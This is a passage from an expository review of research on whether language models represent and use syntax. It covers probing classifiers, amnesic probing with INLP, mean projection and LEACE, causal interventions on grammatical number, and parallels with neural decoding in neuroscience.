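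They also compared individual sentences in four difficult sets, checking whether the probe recovered the most relevant edge and whether the model got the pair right. In three of the sets, the two outcomes matched for only 40 to 60 per cent of sentences in most models. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the outcomes would match by chance. If a probe recovers the edge in 80 per cent of sentences and the model gets 40 per cent right, unrelated outcomes would match 44 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6). A match rate of 55 per cent would then indicate a modest relation. If either the probe or the model were right half the time, unrelated outcomes would match half the time.

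A further test avoids this difficulty. For each model and each of the 67 sets, Agarwal and colleagues compared the accuracy of the trees for pairs the model got right with their accuracy for pairs it got wrong. There were only eight sets in which at least five of the 32 models had significantly more accurate trees for the pairs they got right.

### What a correlation across models can show

A strong correlation between BLiMP scores and how easily trees can be decoded would not have shown that models use the trees. Graichen and colleagues confirm that BLiMP scores generally rise with model size and the amount of training data, and either could also make trees easier to decode.

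A weak correlation doesn't show that models ignore the trees either. Suppose every model represents subjects well enough to choose the right form of the verb, but some models handle rare words badly. All of them would use syntax, yet the accuracy of their trees would not predict their scores. Agarwal and colleagues did not change any model's representations, so their study can't directly test whether the models use the trees.

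Their sample also does not rule out a real relation. An adjusted R² of 0.049 with 32 models corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.6. The uncertainty is probably greater than this, because many of the models belong to the same families, such as the four sizes of GPT-2, and so are not independent.

A narrow range of scores can also hide a relation. Suppose the correlation were 0.7 among models whose probe scores varied widely. In a sample where the standard deviation of those scores was only 30 per cent as large, we would expect a correlation of about 0.28, which is what Agarwal and colleagues' figures imply. Too little spread in BLiMP accuracy would have a similar effect, and they mention this problem for the head-word probe. Limited spread can't be the whole explanation, though, because both probe and model scores varied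 substantially in the difficult sets, where the outcomes still matched poorly.

The measure of grammar, BLiMP, has limits as well. Graichen and colleagues point out that it covers only what fits into minimal pairs and weights very different phenomena equally. A sentence's probability also depends on more than its grammar. In "The key to the cabinets are on the table", the verb is wrong, but people often make this mistake, so a good language model should not assign the sentence a very low probability.

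In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On BLiMP and two other English tests, the probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' probabilities did. They were worse than the probabilities at telling plausible from implausible sentences, so they weren't simply detecting unlikely text. With Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained only on English ranked acceptable Swedish sentences above unacceptable ones 83 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the model's probabilities.

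*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 25 models and an even simpler probe, the difference between the average vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A probe fitted to one kind of error often worked on others. This suggests that the vectors contain information about grammaticality that the models' probabilities don't fully reflect. The gap need not be a failure, since the models' task is to predict text as people write it, including the mistakes.

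### The exclusive-or of two unrelated properties

Grammar is plausibly useful to a language model, so it is a poor test of whether models encode features they do not need. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) used a property with no obvious purpose. Marks took statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The property was the exclusive-or (XOR) of "begins with Alice" and "contains *not*", which is true when exactly one of the two holds.

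Linear probes on layer 14 of Llama 2 13B predicted this combination almost perfectly. They also succeeded on other arbitrary pairs, such as whether a text ended with *true* or *false* followed by *banana* or *shed*. Marks had run the experiments to disprove fellow researcher Rohin Shah's suggestion that a model might represent such combinations without an obvious need for them.

The result is surprising because a linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or from the two properties alone. Let a and b be 1 when a property holds and 0 when it doesn't, and let the probe answer "yes" when w₁a + w₂b + c is positive. To be right in all four cases, it needs

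- c < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c < 0, for neither and both
- w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, for exactly one

Adding the two conditions on the first line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0, while adding those on the second gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. These can't both be true, so the probe must get at least one of the four cases wrong, which limits its accuracy to 75 per cent when the cases are equally common. A higher score means the vectors contain something beyond the separate effects of the two properties.

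Marks then shuffled the weights inside each part of the model, which destroys what it has learned but keeps the weights' general statistics. Probes could still detect *Alice* and *not*, but their accuracy on the exclusive-or of the two was no higher than 75 per cent. In this experiment, then, the exclusive-or was reliably decodable only after training. Comparison with an untrained baseline can't rule out incidental encoding, because the exclusive-or passes that test even though nobody has identified what the model would need it for.

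It is unclear how common this is. In the discussion of the post, one commenter reported a preliminary result from another model, in which probes were over 90 per cent accurate on each of two properties but at most 75 per cent accurate on their exclusive-or. Another commenter found that probes on Pythia-70M, a very small model, passed 75 per cent only in the last layer and at one point in training.

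### Where the exclusive-or might come from

A model may compute some of these combinations because they are useful. Adding *not* reverses whether a statement is true, so combining negation with other properties could help a model predict text. A model might also compute many combinations in its early layers, before it has determined which ones it needs. Neither idea explains well why a model would combine *true* with *banana*.

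Interference between features could produce the exclusive-or even if the model does not need it. Suppose the model represents "begins with Alice" slightly differently when the statement contains *not*, perhaps because the same components handle both. If the difference is consistent, even a small one turns the flat parallelogram formed by the vectors for the four cases into a three-dimensional shape with four corners. A plane can then separate any two corners from the other two.

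*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows how exclusive-or can arise as a by-product of a different calculation. Newgas trained a small network to compute "and" for every pair of 100 inputs, only three of which were active at a time. For any two inputs, the network's units fall into four groups, depending on whether each input's weight is positive or negative. The table gives each group's approximate output, ignoring the other 98 inputs.

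| First input | Second input | Both positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let P, Q, R and S be the outputs of the four groups, from left to right. The network learned to compute "and", which is given by 4(P − Q − R + S). The exclusive-or can also be decoded, as (20/3)(Q + R) − (40/3)S, although the network was not trained to compute it. When only the first input is active, for example, this expression equals (20/3) × 0.15 = 1. Any other yes-or-no function of the two inputs can be decoded in the same way.

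Newgas found a similar pattern when the first layer's weights were random and fixed, so the pattern may not always require training. This seems to conflict with Marks's result for the shuffled model, but Newgas's toy network had up to 10,000 units for its 100 inputs. A commenter on Marks's post found that random networks made the exclusive-or decodable only if the input contained many copies of each feature.

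Not every combination of properties can be decodable at once. Another commenter proved that, for n independent properties, a vector needs roughly 2^(n/2) numbers for linear probes to decode the exclusive-or of every subset without error. Llama 2 13B's vectors have 5,120 numbers, enough for at most 24 properties.

Even a few such combinations could make a probe unreliable. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for plural nouns using only sentences without *not*. In those sentences, "plural" and "plural or negated, but not both" give the same labels, so the probe could learn either. On negated sentences, the two give opposite labels. Marks argues that if both were equally prominent in the vectors, a probe would learn an even mixture of the two and do no better than chance on negated sentences.

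Probes usually generalise better than that. This may be because researchers often penalise large weights when training a probe, and in Newgas's network, decoding the exclusive-or takes larger weights than decoding a single input. In Marks's experiments, a probe trained to recognise true statements beginning with "Alice:" also worked on statements beginning with "Bob:", but one trained on statements without *not* transferred less well to their negations.

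## What does removing a feature show about its use?

A probe can find a property that the model doesn't use, so researchers test for use by changing the model's vectors, most directly by removing the property. If the model then predicts words as well as before, its later computation did not depend on what they removed. If it predicts them worse, it may have used the property, or the removal may have damaged something else. The main difficulty is telling these two explanations apart.

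### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to BERT in five steps:

1. Run BERT on a treebank and store each word's vector from the last layer.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the property from these vectors.
3. Delete from every vector the directions that the probe relies on.
4. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe beats the majority baseline by more than a point.
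5. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's output step and measure how often it still gives the right word.

Steps 2 to 4 are an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. For a yes-or-no property, the probe has a single list of weights θ, and the deletion is

h′ = h − (θ·h / ‖θ‖²) θ

If h is (3, 1) and θ is (1, 1), then θ·h is 4 and ‖θ‖² is 2, so the formula subtracts 2 from each number and gives (1, −1). The probe's score for the new vector is 1 − 1 = 0. Every other word also scores 0, so this probe can no longer tell words apart. With several tags, the probe has a row of weights for each tag, and each round deletes one direction per row. For 45 fine-grained part-of-speech tags, Elazar and colleagues needed 13 rounds and deleted 585 directions from vectors of 768 numbers.

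Deleting that many directions would harm word prediction whatever they encoded, so the first control deletes the same number of random directions. If this does as much damage as the targeted deletion, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property.

The second control tests whether INLP also deleted features correlated with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence. Elazar and colleagues attached 32 extra numbers to each altered vector to represent the word's gold label, then retrained the output step. If BERT lost only the property, restoring the label should restore its accuracy. This test is lenient, because retraining may also help the output step use whatever else remains in the vector. Even with nothing deleted, adding labels and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

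### Results for BERT

Before any deletion, BERT gave the right word about 94 per cent of the time. The last three columns show its accuracy afterwards.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Majority baseline | Directions deleted | Property removed | Random directions deleted | Label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
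| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Removing the fine-grained tags cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 12.3 per cent, while random deletion left it at 56.5 per cent. Phrase boundaries were almost as easy to decode, at about 85 per cent, but removing them made no difference. Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't show how important a property is, and they report a rank correlation of only about 0.09 between probe accuracy and the damage from removal. The contrast between tags and phrase boundaries supports their conclusion better than the correlation does. A comparison of six properties could miss even a strong correlation, and the damage also depends on how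 many directions the researchers deleted.

The result for phrase boundaries concerns only BERT's last step. In this experiment the input included the word BERT had to predict, so that step mostly had to reproduce it. Because BERT was trained to predict hidden words, Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the word hidden. Accuracy fell from about 57 per cent to 6.0 after they removed the fine-grained tags and to 24.7 after random deletion, but removing either kind of phrase boundary lowered it by at most 1.5 points. They then removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers and found small losses, which were largest in layers 5 to 7. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries partway through but no longer need them at the end.

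Removing part-of-speech information reduced BERT's accuracy mostly on function words. When the 12 coarse tags were removed, accuracy in predicting a hidden word dropped from 82.3 to 16.6 per cent for determiners and from 78.0 to 4.3 for conjunctions, but only from 42.9 to 34.3 for nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced *and* with *rotate* and *a* with *final*. Losing a tag like "determiner" reduces accuracy more because that tag leaves only a few likely words, while "noun" leaves thousands.

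This also makes the fine-grained result harder to interpret. The Penn tag TO applies only to the word *to*, and commas have their own tag. Removing such a tag from a vector also removes much of what identifies the word. Restoring the label doesn't reveal this problem, because the label also identifies the word. Some of the drop may therefore come from losing the word's identity rather than from losing a grammatical category that BERT uses to choose words.

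### The 2025 repetition

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the six properties. They could not obtain the data for phrase boundaries, so that finding remains unchecked. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy with the word visible. Each pair of figures gives the accuracy after targeted removal, then after deleting the same number of random directions.

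| Method | 45 tags | Dependency labels | 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 12.3 / 56.5 | 7.1 / 12.3 | 61.9 / 89.7 |
| INLP, repetition | 14.6 / 4.9 | 8.7 / 4.7 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 65.4 / 93.9 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 71.0 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the targeted ones, for both the fine-grained tags and the dependency labels. By the method's rule, this result is not evidence that BERT uses either. INLP's result depends on chance factors such as the probes' starting weights, and this time it needed 765 directions for the fine-grained tags instead of 585.

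The random control may also have been too severe. Random directions hardly ever duplicate one another, so deleting 765 of them removes nearly all of a 768-number vector, whereas the directions that INLP finds can overlap. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues deleted 900 INLP directions for the fine-grained tags in the version with hidden words, the test vectors lost only 440 independent dimensions. The altered vectors still resembled the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.47, compared with −0.03 after random deletion. The random deletion therefore apparently destroyed more information, even though it removed the same number of directions. The failed control is a reason to distrust INLP here, but it is not evidence that part of speech is unimportant.

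Mean projection needs no probe. For each tag i, it takes the average vector u_i of the words with that tag, subtracts the average u_r of all other words, and deletes the resulting direction

w_i = u_i − u_r

Mean projection gives every tag the same average vector after a single pass over all the tags. No direction then separates the averages, so a linear probe trained in the usual way predicts the tags no better with the vectors than without them. Mean projection deletes only as many directions as there are tags, 45 instead of the several hundred deleted by INLP. INLP often needs many rounds because the direction that best separates two groups need not be the one that joins their averages, so deleting it leaves some difference between them.

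LEACE, a method devised by Belrose and colleagues, also makes the averages equal, but it takes account of how the numbers in the vectors vary together:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, and W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part in which the tags' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all the ways to make the averages equal, this one changes the vectors least in average squared distance. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property, while mean projection is simpler to compute but sensitive to outliers. In practice, the two methods removed about the same amount. New probes for the fine-grained tags scored 16.7 per cent after mean projection and 16.3 after LEACE, compared with 90.0 on the original vectors and a majority baseline of 13.2.

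With these methods, removing the fine-grained tags lowered BERT's accuracy to 65.4 and 71.0 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions hardly changed it. The original claim that this information matters for word prediction therefore still holds, but the effect is much smaller, with the gap between targeted and random deletion down from 44 points in 2020 to 29 or 23. A gap also remains when the word is hidden. Accuracy then fell from 57.0 per cent to 34.2 with mean projection and to 37.6 with LEACE, while the random controls stayed above 56. The published figures come from a single run, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

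### A task that needs the property

Word prediction draws on many kinds of information, so a drop in accuracy is hard to trace to grammar. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose a task that BERT could not solve without the property they removed. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", the model must prefer *goes* to *go* because *boy* is singular. They took sentences of this kind from Wikipedia and used INLP to remove number from the vector of either the subject or the hidden verb's position. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost.

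| Layer | Number removed from the subject | Number removed from the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Deleting equally many random directions never lowered performance by more than 6 points and had no effect at most layers. BERT evidently relies on number information in the subject's vector until about layer 8 and in the verb's vector from about layer 9, after the information has moved from one to the other. Linear probes could still decode number from the subject's vector almost perfectly at every layer, including the last four, where removing it had no effect. A property can thus be decodable from a word's vector at every layer but used at only some of them.

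Lasri and colleagues also deleted the directions found for verbs from the subject's vector, and the directions found for nouns from the verb's vector. Neither deletion did much harm. This makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the losses, and it suggests that BERT encodes grammatical number along different directions for nouns and verbs. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together can score almost perfectly without revealing this difference.

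To trace how information about number reaches the verb, they then cut attention, the mechanism through which one word's vector draws on another's. When they stopped the hidden verb from attending to the subject, accuracy fell by only about 10 points. When they stopped every word from attending to the subject across a range of layers, it fell by up to 40. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words.

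### Changing a feature instead of deleting it

At worst, removing number leaves a model guessing between two verb forms. Reversing it should make the model choose the wrong form, which general damage can't easily explain. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) describes such a test. Let λ₁ to λ_k be a vector's coordinates along k perpendicular directions b₁ to b_k that encode number. The intervention is

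h′ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λ_k b_k)

With α = 1, the coordinates become zero, which removes the information. With α = 2, each λ becomes −λ, so a singular subject should look plural, and BERT should give *go* a higher probability than *goes* after *boy*. The paper presents this as a case where linear encodings fully determine the verb's form.

Researchers can also intervene on more abstract properties. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changed BERT's vector for a hidden verb to encode the verb as inside or outside a relative clause. In "The officers that the skater admires ___ tired", the verb should agree with *officers*. If BERT treats the blank as part of the relative clause, it should tend to choose a verb that agrees with *skater*. The intervention should have no effect in sentences without relative clauses. The researchers also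 compared the results with those of changes along random directions. Millière reports that BERT's choices shifted systematically in line with English grammar.

Changing an encoding can even improve a model's output. Millière also describes work from 2018 in which Giulianelli and colleagues altered a network's encoding of grammatical number in sentences where it had chosen the wrong verb form. This made the network more accurate, which a random disturbance would rarely do.

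### Correlated features

All these methods depend on finding the right directions. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe may rely on a correlated feature even when the property alone is enough to classify every example correctly. Elazar and colleagues used support vector machines as probes. These find the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes, and a correlated feature can widen that gap.

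Suppose each vector has two numbers. The model's output depends only on the first, and the second encodes grammatical number.

| Word | Label | Original vector | After one round of INLP | After mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | plural | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | plural | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| C | singular | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| D | singular | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (1, 0) |

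The second number alone separates plural from singular, but a probe that uses only that number puts A and C just 1 unit from the boundary. Weighting both numbers equally puts all four words 1.41 units away, so the probe learns equal weights. Deleting the probe's direction sets the first number to zero for A and C, and the model loses its answer for both words, although it never used grammatical number. A second round of probing and deletion would reduce every vector to zeros.

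Mean projection avoids this error. The plural words average (0, 2) and the singular words average (0, −2), so mean projection deletes only the second number. But if A and C were twice as common as B and D, the averages would also differ in the first number, and mean projection would reduce A's first number from 1 to 0.77. Mean projection avoids errors that come from how a probe draws its boundary, but it can't separate features that are correlated in the data.

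Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained models. They trained a RoBERTa-based classifier to recognise contradictions between sentences, using examples that were all the same in whether they contained words like *nobody*, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on the presence of such words. They then used INLP to remove this property. The classifier ended up guessing at random when the data used for removal had a correlation between the property and contradiction, but not when the two were uncorrelated. They conclude that amnesic probing can make a model appear to use a property that it doesn't use.

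The random control cannot show whether losing the correlated feature caused the drop in accuracy, because random directions have no special connection with that feature. Restoring the label is a better test. Adding the label "plural" to word A's altered vector would not restore the information that its first number had been 1, so if the model relied on that lost feature, accuracy should recover only as far as the label predicts it. Part of speech predicts a great deal about a word, so even a full recovery would not be conclusive evidence that the model uses part of speech itself.

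### Copies that survive

A removal can also leave behind information that the model can still use. Many researchers delete only the one direction that a probe found, and if the output doesn't change, they conclude that the model doesn't use the property. *Refit the Probe* shows why this doesn't follow, using a vector that holds the same answer twice, (y, y). If the first copy is deleted, a probe that reads it fails, but a new probe can read the second copy, and so can the model.

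This happened in one of the study's networks, which was trained to report whether a string of digits had contained an odd or even number of ones so far. After the researchers deleted the probe's direction, a new probe scored 0.988, compared with 0.987 before. Across this task and another that tracked a running sequence of permutations, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9 per cent of the networks' accuracy above chance, which made the features look unused. But the networks relied on them. Deleting all the directions that INLP found removed 78 to 98 per cent of that accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while random deletions of the same size removed less than 4 per cent.

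INLP and LEACE target linear copies of a property at the layer where they are applied, but other copies may survive in a nonlinear form or in the vectors of neighbouring words. When Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse tags from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. If later layers can rebuild a property, a small change in the output after its removal is weak evidence that the model doesn't depend on it. Training new probes after the deletion, including on later layers, is a check that takes little compute.

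### Brackets: decodable depth that hardly matters

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model must track the type of the most recently opened bracket that is still open, but not the depth, which is the number of brackets currently open. The models had two layers and vectors of up to 64 numbers, and they closed at least 98 per cent of distant brackets correctly.

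Linear probes could still decode depth, explaining 71 to 89 per cent of its variation on the harder versions of the task. Yet deleting the probe's direction for depth from those models did not lower their accuracy. Similarly, deleting eight probe directions for the distance between brackets in the nesting structure lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 48.5 for eight random directions. But when Sharma and colleagues stopped the closing position from attending to the matching open bracket, accuracy fell by 97 points, compared with 1.4 when they blocked a random connection.

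*Refit the Probe* found the opposite for depth in one transformer that was trained to report it. Deleting 32 depth directions removed 83 per cent of the transformer's accuracy above chance, while deleting random directions removed 4 per cent. Depth can also be read from networks that were not trained to output it.

The bracket study is the clearest case of information that is decodable but barely affects the output, though it doesn't show that the models never use it. The probes read the last layer, and the deletions appear to have been made there too, after attention had already found the matching bracket. When Sharma and colleagues deleted the probe's directions from the vectors that determine where attention goes, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from nearly 1. That deletion removed 8 to 32 of the 64 dimensions and had no random control, so it may have caused general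 damage. Still, the result fits the pattern for noun number in BERT, where removal has an effect only before the information has moved on. Copies of the depth information may also have survived, since the probe had only one direction to delete.

### Other dissociations from 2026

Three further studies from 2026 found gaps between what can be decoded from larger models and what those models use. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) recovered the category of a concept from Qwen3 14B with 58 to 90 per cent accuracy, depending on the subject area. Swapping one category's direction for another's, however, changed the model's answer as intended only 12 to 55 per cent of the time. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six Pythia models at eight points in training. In 43 of the 48 combinations, pushing the vectors along an almost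 perfect probe's direction had no more effect than a random push. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, deleting features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's score about five times as much as deleting features that mattered to both probe and model, but it changed far fewer of the model's answers.

The first two studies tested whether a direction can steer a model, which is a stricter test than whether the model uses the property. The direction from which a probe most easily decodes the property may not be the one that later layers use, so a failed attempt to steer the model may mean only that the researchers chose the wrong direction.

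### Errors in the labels

Every method of removal takes its directions from labelled words, so errors in the labels affect what it deletes. Random errors may do little harm to mean projection. Suppose a share a of the words labelled as nouns are really verbs, and a share b of those labelled as verbs are really nouns. If the errors are unrelated to anything else in the vectors, the difference between the two observed averages is

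(1 − a − b)(u_noun − u_verb)

The errors shorten the difference but don't change its direction, and the projection depends only on the direction. INLP is more vulnerable because each probe can overfit to random errors and add a direction that has little to do with the property.

Systematic labelling errors change the direction being deleted. If a tagger labels singular names ending in *-s* as plural, the average "plural" vector shifts towards names with that ending, and deleting it will also remove some information about names and spelling. INLP removes more, because it continues until no linear probe can predict the labels, including the wrong ones. BERT might then fail to predict *Justus* because it has lost information about the spelling, and this would be mistaken for evidence that it uses number. Restoring the labels wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the restored labels contain the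 same errors.

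## When is it fair to say that a model represents a part of speech?

A probe may predict part of speech from a model's vectors, and removing that information may make the model worse at predicting words, but the researcher still chose the categories. A probe trained on the Penn Treebank can output only the treebank's tags, even if the model groups words differently.

### Words that don't fit the tagset

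Manning ends his study of tagging errors by asking whether every word in a sentence has one discrete category. Most words seem to have one, but *worth*, which the treebank tags inconsistently, does not seem to. One descriptive grammar of English treats it as a preposition in one chapter and as an adjective in another. Huddleston and Pullum class it as an adjective but concede that it "differs markedly from central members of the adjective category". Manning attributes its mixed behavior to gradual historical change.

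A probe can only divide its probability among the tags, so it cannot output "partly an adjective and partly a preposition". The treebank has 65 adjective tags and 10 preposition tags for *worth*. If nothing in the vectors reveals which tag an annotator chose, the probe minimises its cross-entropy by always giving adjective a probability of about 0.87 (65/75) and preposition about 0.13. These numbers reflect how often annotators chose each tag, not how the model processes *worth*. The probe might produce a similar split for *set* in "They set up absurd situations", even though the verb is either present or past and the sentence doesn't show which.

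Annotators also have to choose between criteria that conflict. In "the United States is changing", *States* has a plural form, but the phrase takes a singular verb. Under the Penn guidelines, annotators should preferably tag words by their function in the sentence, which would make *States* singular, but they tagged such names by form about three-quarters of the time. A model that predicts *is* after "the United States" treats the phrase as singular, while a probe trained on the treebank will tend to output "plural" and be scored as correct. The model's prediction and the probe's output therefore reflect different properties, both called "number".

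Manning also suspects that many annotators follow the school definition of a noun as a person, place or thing, rather than strictly grammatical tests. If so, a probe could match their labels by detecting words for things.

A high probing score doesn't show that the model's categories match those in the tagset. Elazar and colleagues' probes predicted both 45 fine tags and 12 coarse ones from the same BERT vectors with about 90 per cent accuracy, so the scores are no reason to prefer either set. The model's categories may also divide words differently from a grammarian's. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes number along different directions for nouns and verbs, although grammars use the single term "plural" for both.

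### Three conditions for representation

In machine learning, every vector a model computes is called a representation, whatever the model does with it. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, to explain behaviour by claiming that a system would have failed at a task if it hadn't represented a particular property. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) uses this stricter sense and proposes three conditions for saying that a model represents a property, with a test for each.

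| Condition | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Information: the vectors carry information about the property | Train a probe | Its cross-entropy on unseen text is below a chosen threshold |
| Use: the model uses this information for its task | Reduce the information and leave everything else alone | The output gets worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation: a vector can represent the property wrongly | Change the vector so that probes move towards the correct label, and leave everything else alone | The output improves in the expected way |

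The test for use is hard to carry out because nobody knows how a model's later layers decode the information. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. If h is the original vector, a(h) is the altered one and g is a probe, the alteration must make the probe less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Here H is the entropy of the probe's output. The inequality must hold for every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the way the later layers read the vector. Harding suggests considering only the smallest linear probes that succeed, but regards the choice of probes as an open problem. Probes for all other properties should give almost the same output as before.

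The phrase "in the expected way" rules out some misleading results. Suppose a model gives *is* a probability of 99 per cent and *are* 1 per cent after "the man with the children". If removing information about grammatical number changes these to 50 per cent each, the model has lost the distinction the researcher meant to remove. If the model instead gives *was* 99 per cent and *were* 1 per cent, its output has changed, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

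Researchers cannot check every other property the vectors might represent, and some properties may be impossible to separate. Harding accepts that there may then be no fact about which of two properties the vectors represent. This could be true of part of speech. If every change to the vectors that affected "noun" also affected "word for a thing", there would be little reason to say that the model represents the grammatical category rather than the category of meaning.

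The third condition separates representing something wrongly from not representing it at all. Harding imagines a version of BERT, trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, that labels "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that it treats *waltzes* as a verb. To test this, a researcher would alter the vector for *waltzes* until the probes' predictions shift towards "noun". If the explanation is right, BERT should then give a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical.

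A 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues came close to this test for grammatical number. They altered a network's encoding in sentences where it had chosen the wrong verb form, and the network became more accurate. Amnesic probing doesn't test the third condition for part of speech, because it deletes part-of-speech information instead of correcting it.

Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition, and expects experiments to meet them to different degrees. *Representation in large language models* (2025) raises two objections. First, Harding's conditions apply only relative to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. Second, a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success. For example, an animal that flees from every rustle is usually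 wrong that a predator is there, but it survives. This is a problem for Harding's third test, which identifies an error by whether correcting it improves performance.

### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists train similar classifiers on brain scans. In a typical experiment, a person looks at pictures while a scanner records activity in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. A linear classifier then predicts from this activity what the person was looking at. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against what they call the "decoder's dictum", the idea that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argue that the dictum is false because researchers rarely know what information the classifier relies on.

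The most persuasive evidence that decoding accuracy can mislead comes from brain areas that neuroscientists already understand by other means. Most cells in an area called V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion. Yet one study decoded motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and only 65 per cent from V5/MT+. In another case, recordings from single cells showed that some areas of the macaque brain strongly represent the identity of faces, but classifiers couldn't decode it from scans of the same areas. Ranking brain areas by decoding accuracy can therefore give the wrong order, and ranking a language model's layers this way may carry the same risk.

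Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, make a careful case for decoding. A neuron can compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a linear classifier succeeds, a later neuron could read the same information in one step. For example, the retina's response contains everything needed to tell cats from dogs, but in a form so tangled that a linear classifier trained on some cats and dogs shouldn't work on others. If a linear classifier applied to responses in a later brain area does work on new animals, the brain has made the information more accessible.

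They also acknowledge that decoding puts only weak constraints on theories of how the brain computes, and that a classifier's weights are hard to interpret. Suppose one voxel records a signal plus noise, s + n, and a second records only the noise, n. The best linear classifier subtracts the second from the first to recover s, so it gives the second voxel a large weight even though that voxel alone carries no information about the picture. A part-of-speech probe may likewise put large weights on numbers that don't encode part of speech.

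Ritchie and colleagues accept that linear classifiers are biologically plausible but call them "informationally greedy", because the classifiers use any information that distinguishes the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Neuroscientists still disagree about what successful decoding shows. *Canonical template tracking* treats above-chance decoding as informative about the content of brain representations, while *Neural representation of phonological wordform in temporal cortex* counts information as a functional representation only if it also influences later processing.

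The case for inferring representation from linear decoding is stronger for language models than for brains. A voxel in a brain scan combines the activity of many neurons, so a classifier may pick up quirks of the measurement. A probe reads the exact numbers that the next layer receives, and that layer starts by computing weighted sums of them, usually after rescaling. The next layer can therefore access a linearly decodable property. But probes, like brain classifiers, can exploit information that the system itself doesn't use, so researchers need to test separately whether the model uses it.

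Ritchie and colleagues don't think it is enough for decoding accuracy to correlate with behaviour, because the decoded information may only be correlated with the information that drives the behaviour. They would prefer to use a psychological model to predict behaviour from the layout of the activity patterns. In two studies they cite, people categorised a picture faster the further its activity pattern lay from the classifier's boundary. A comparable test for a language model would be whether a word's distance from the boundary between nouns and verbs predicts how strongly the model favours continuations that suit a noun.

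### "The old man the boats"

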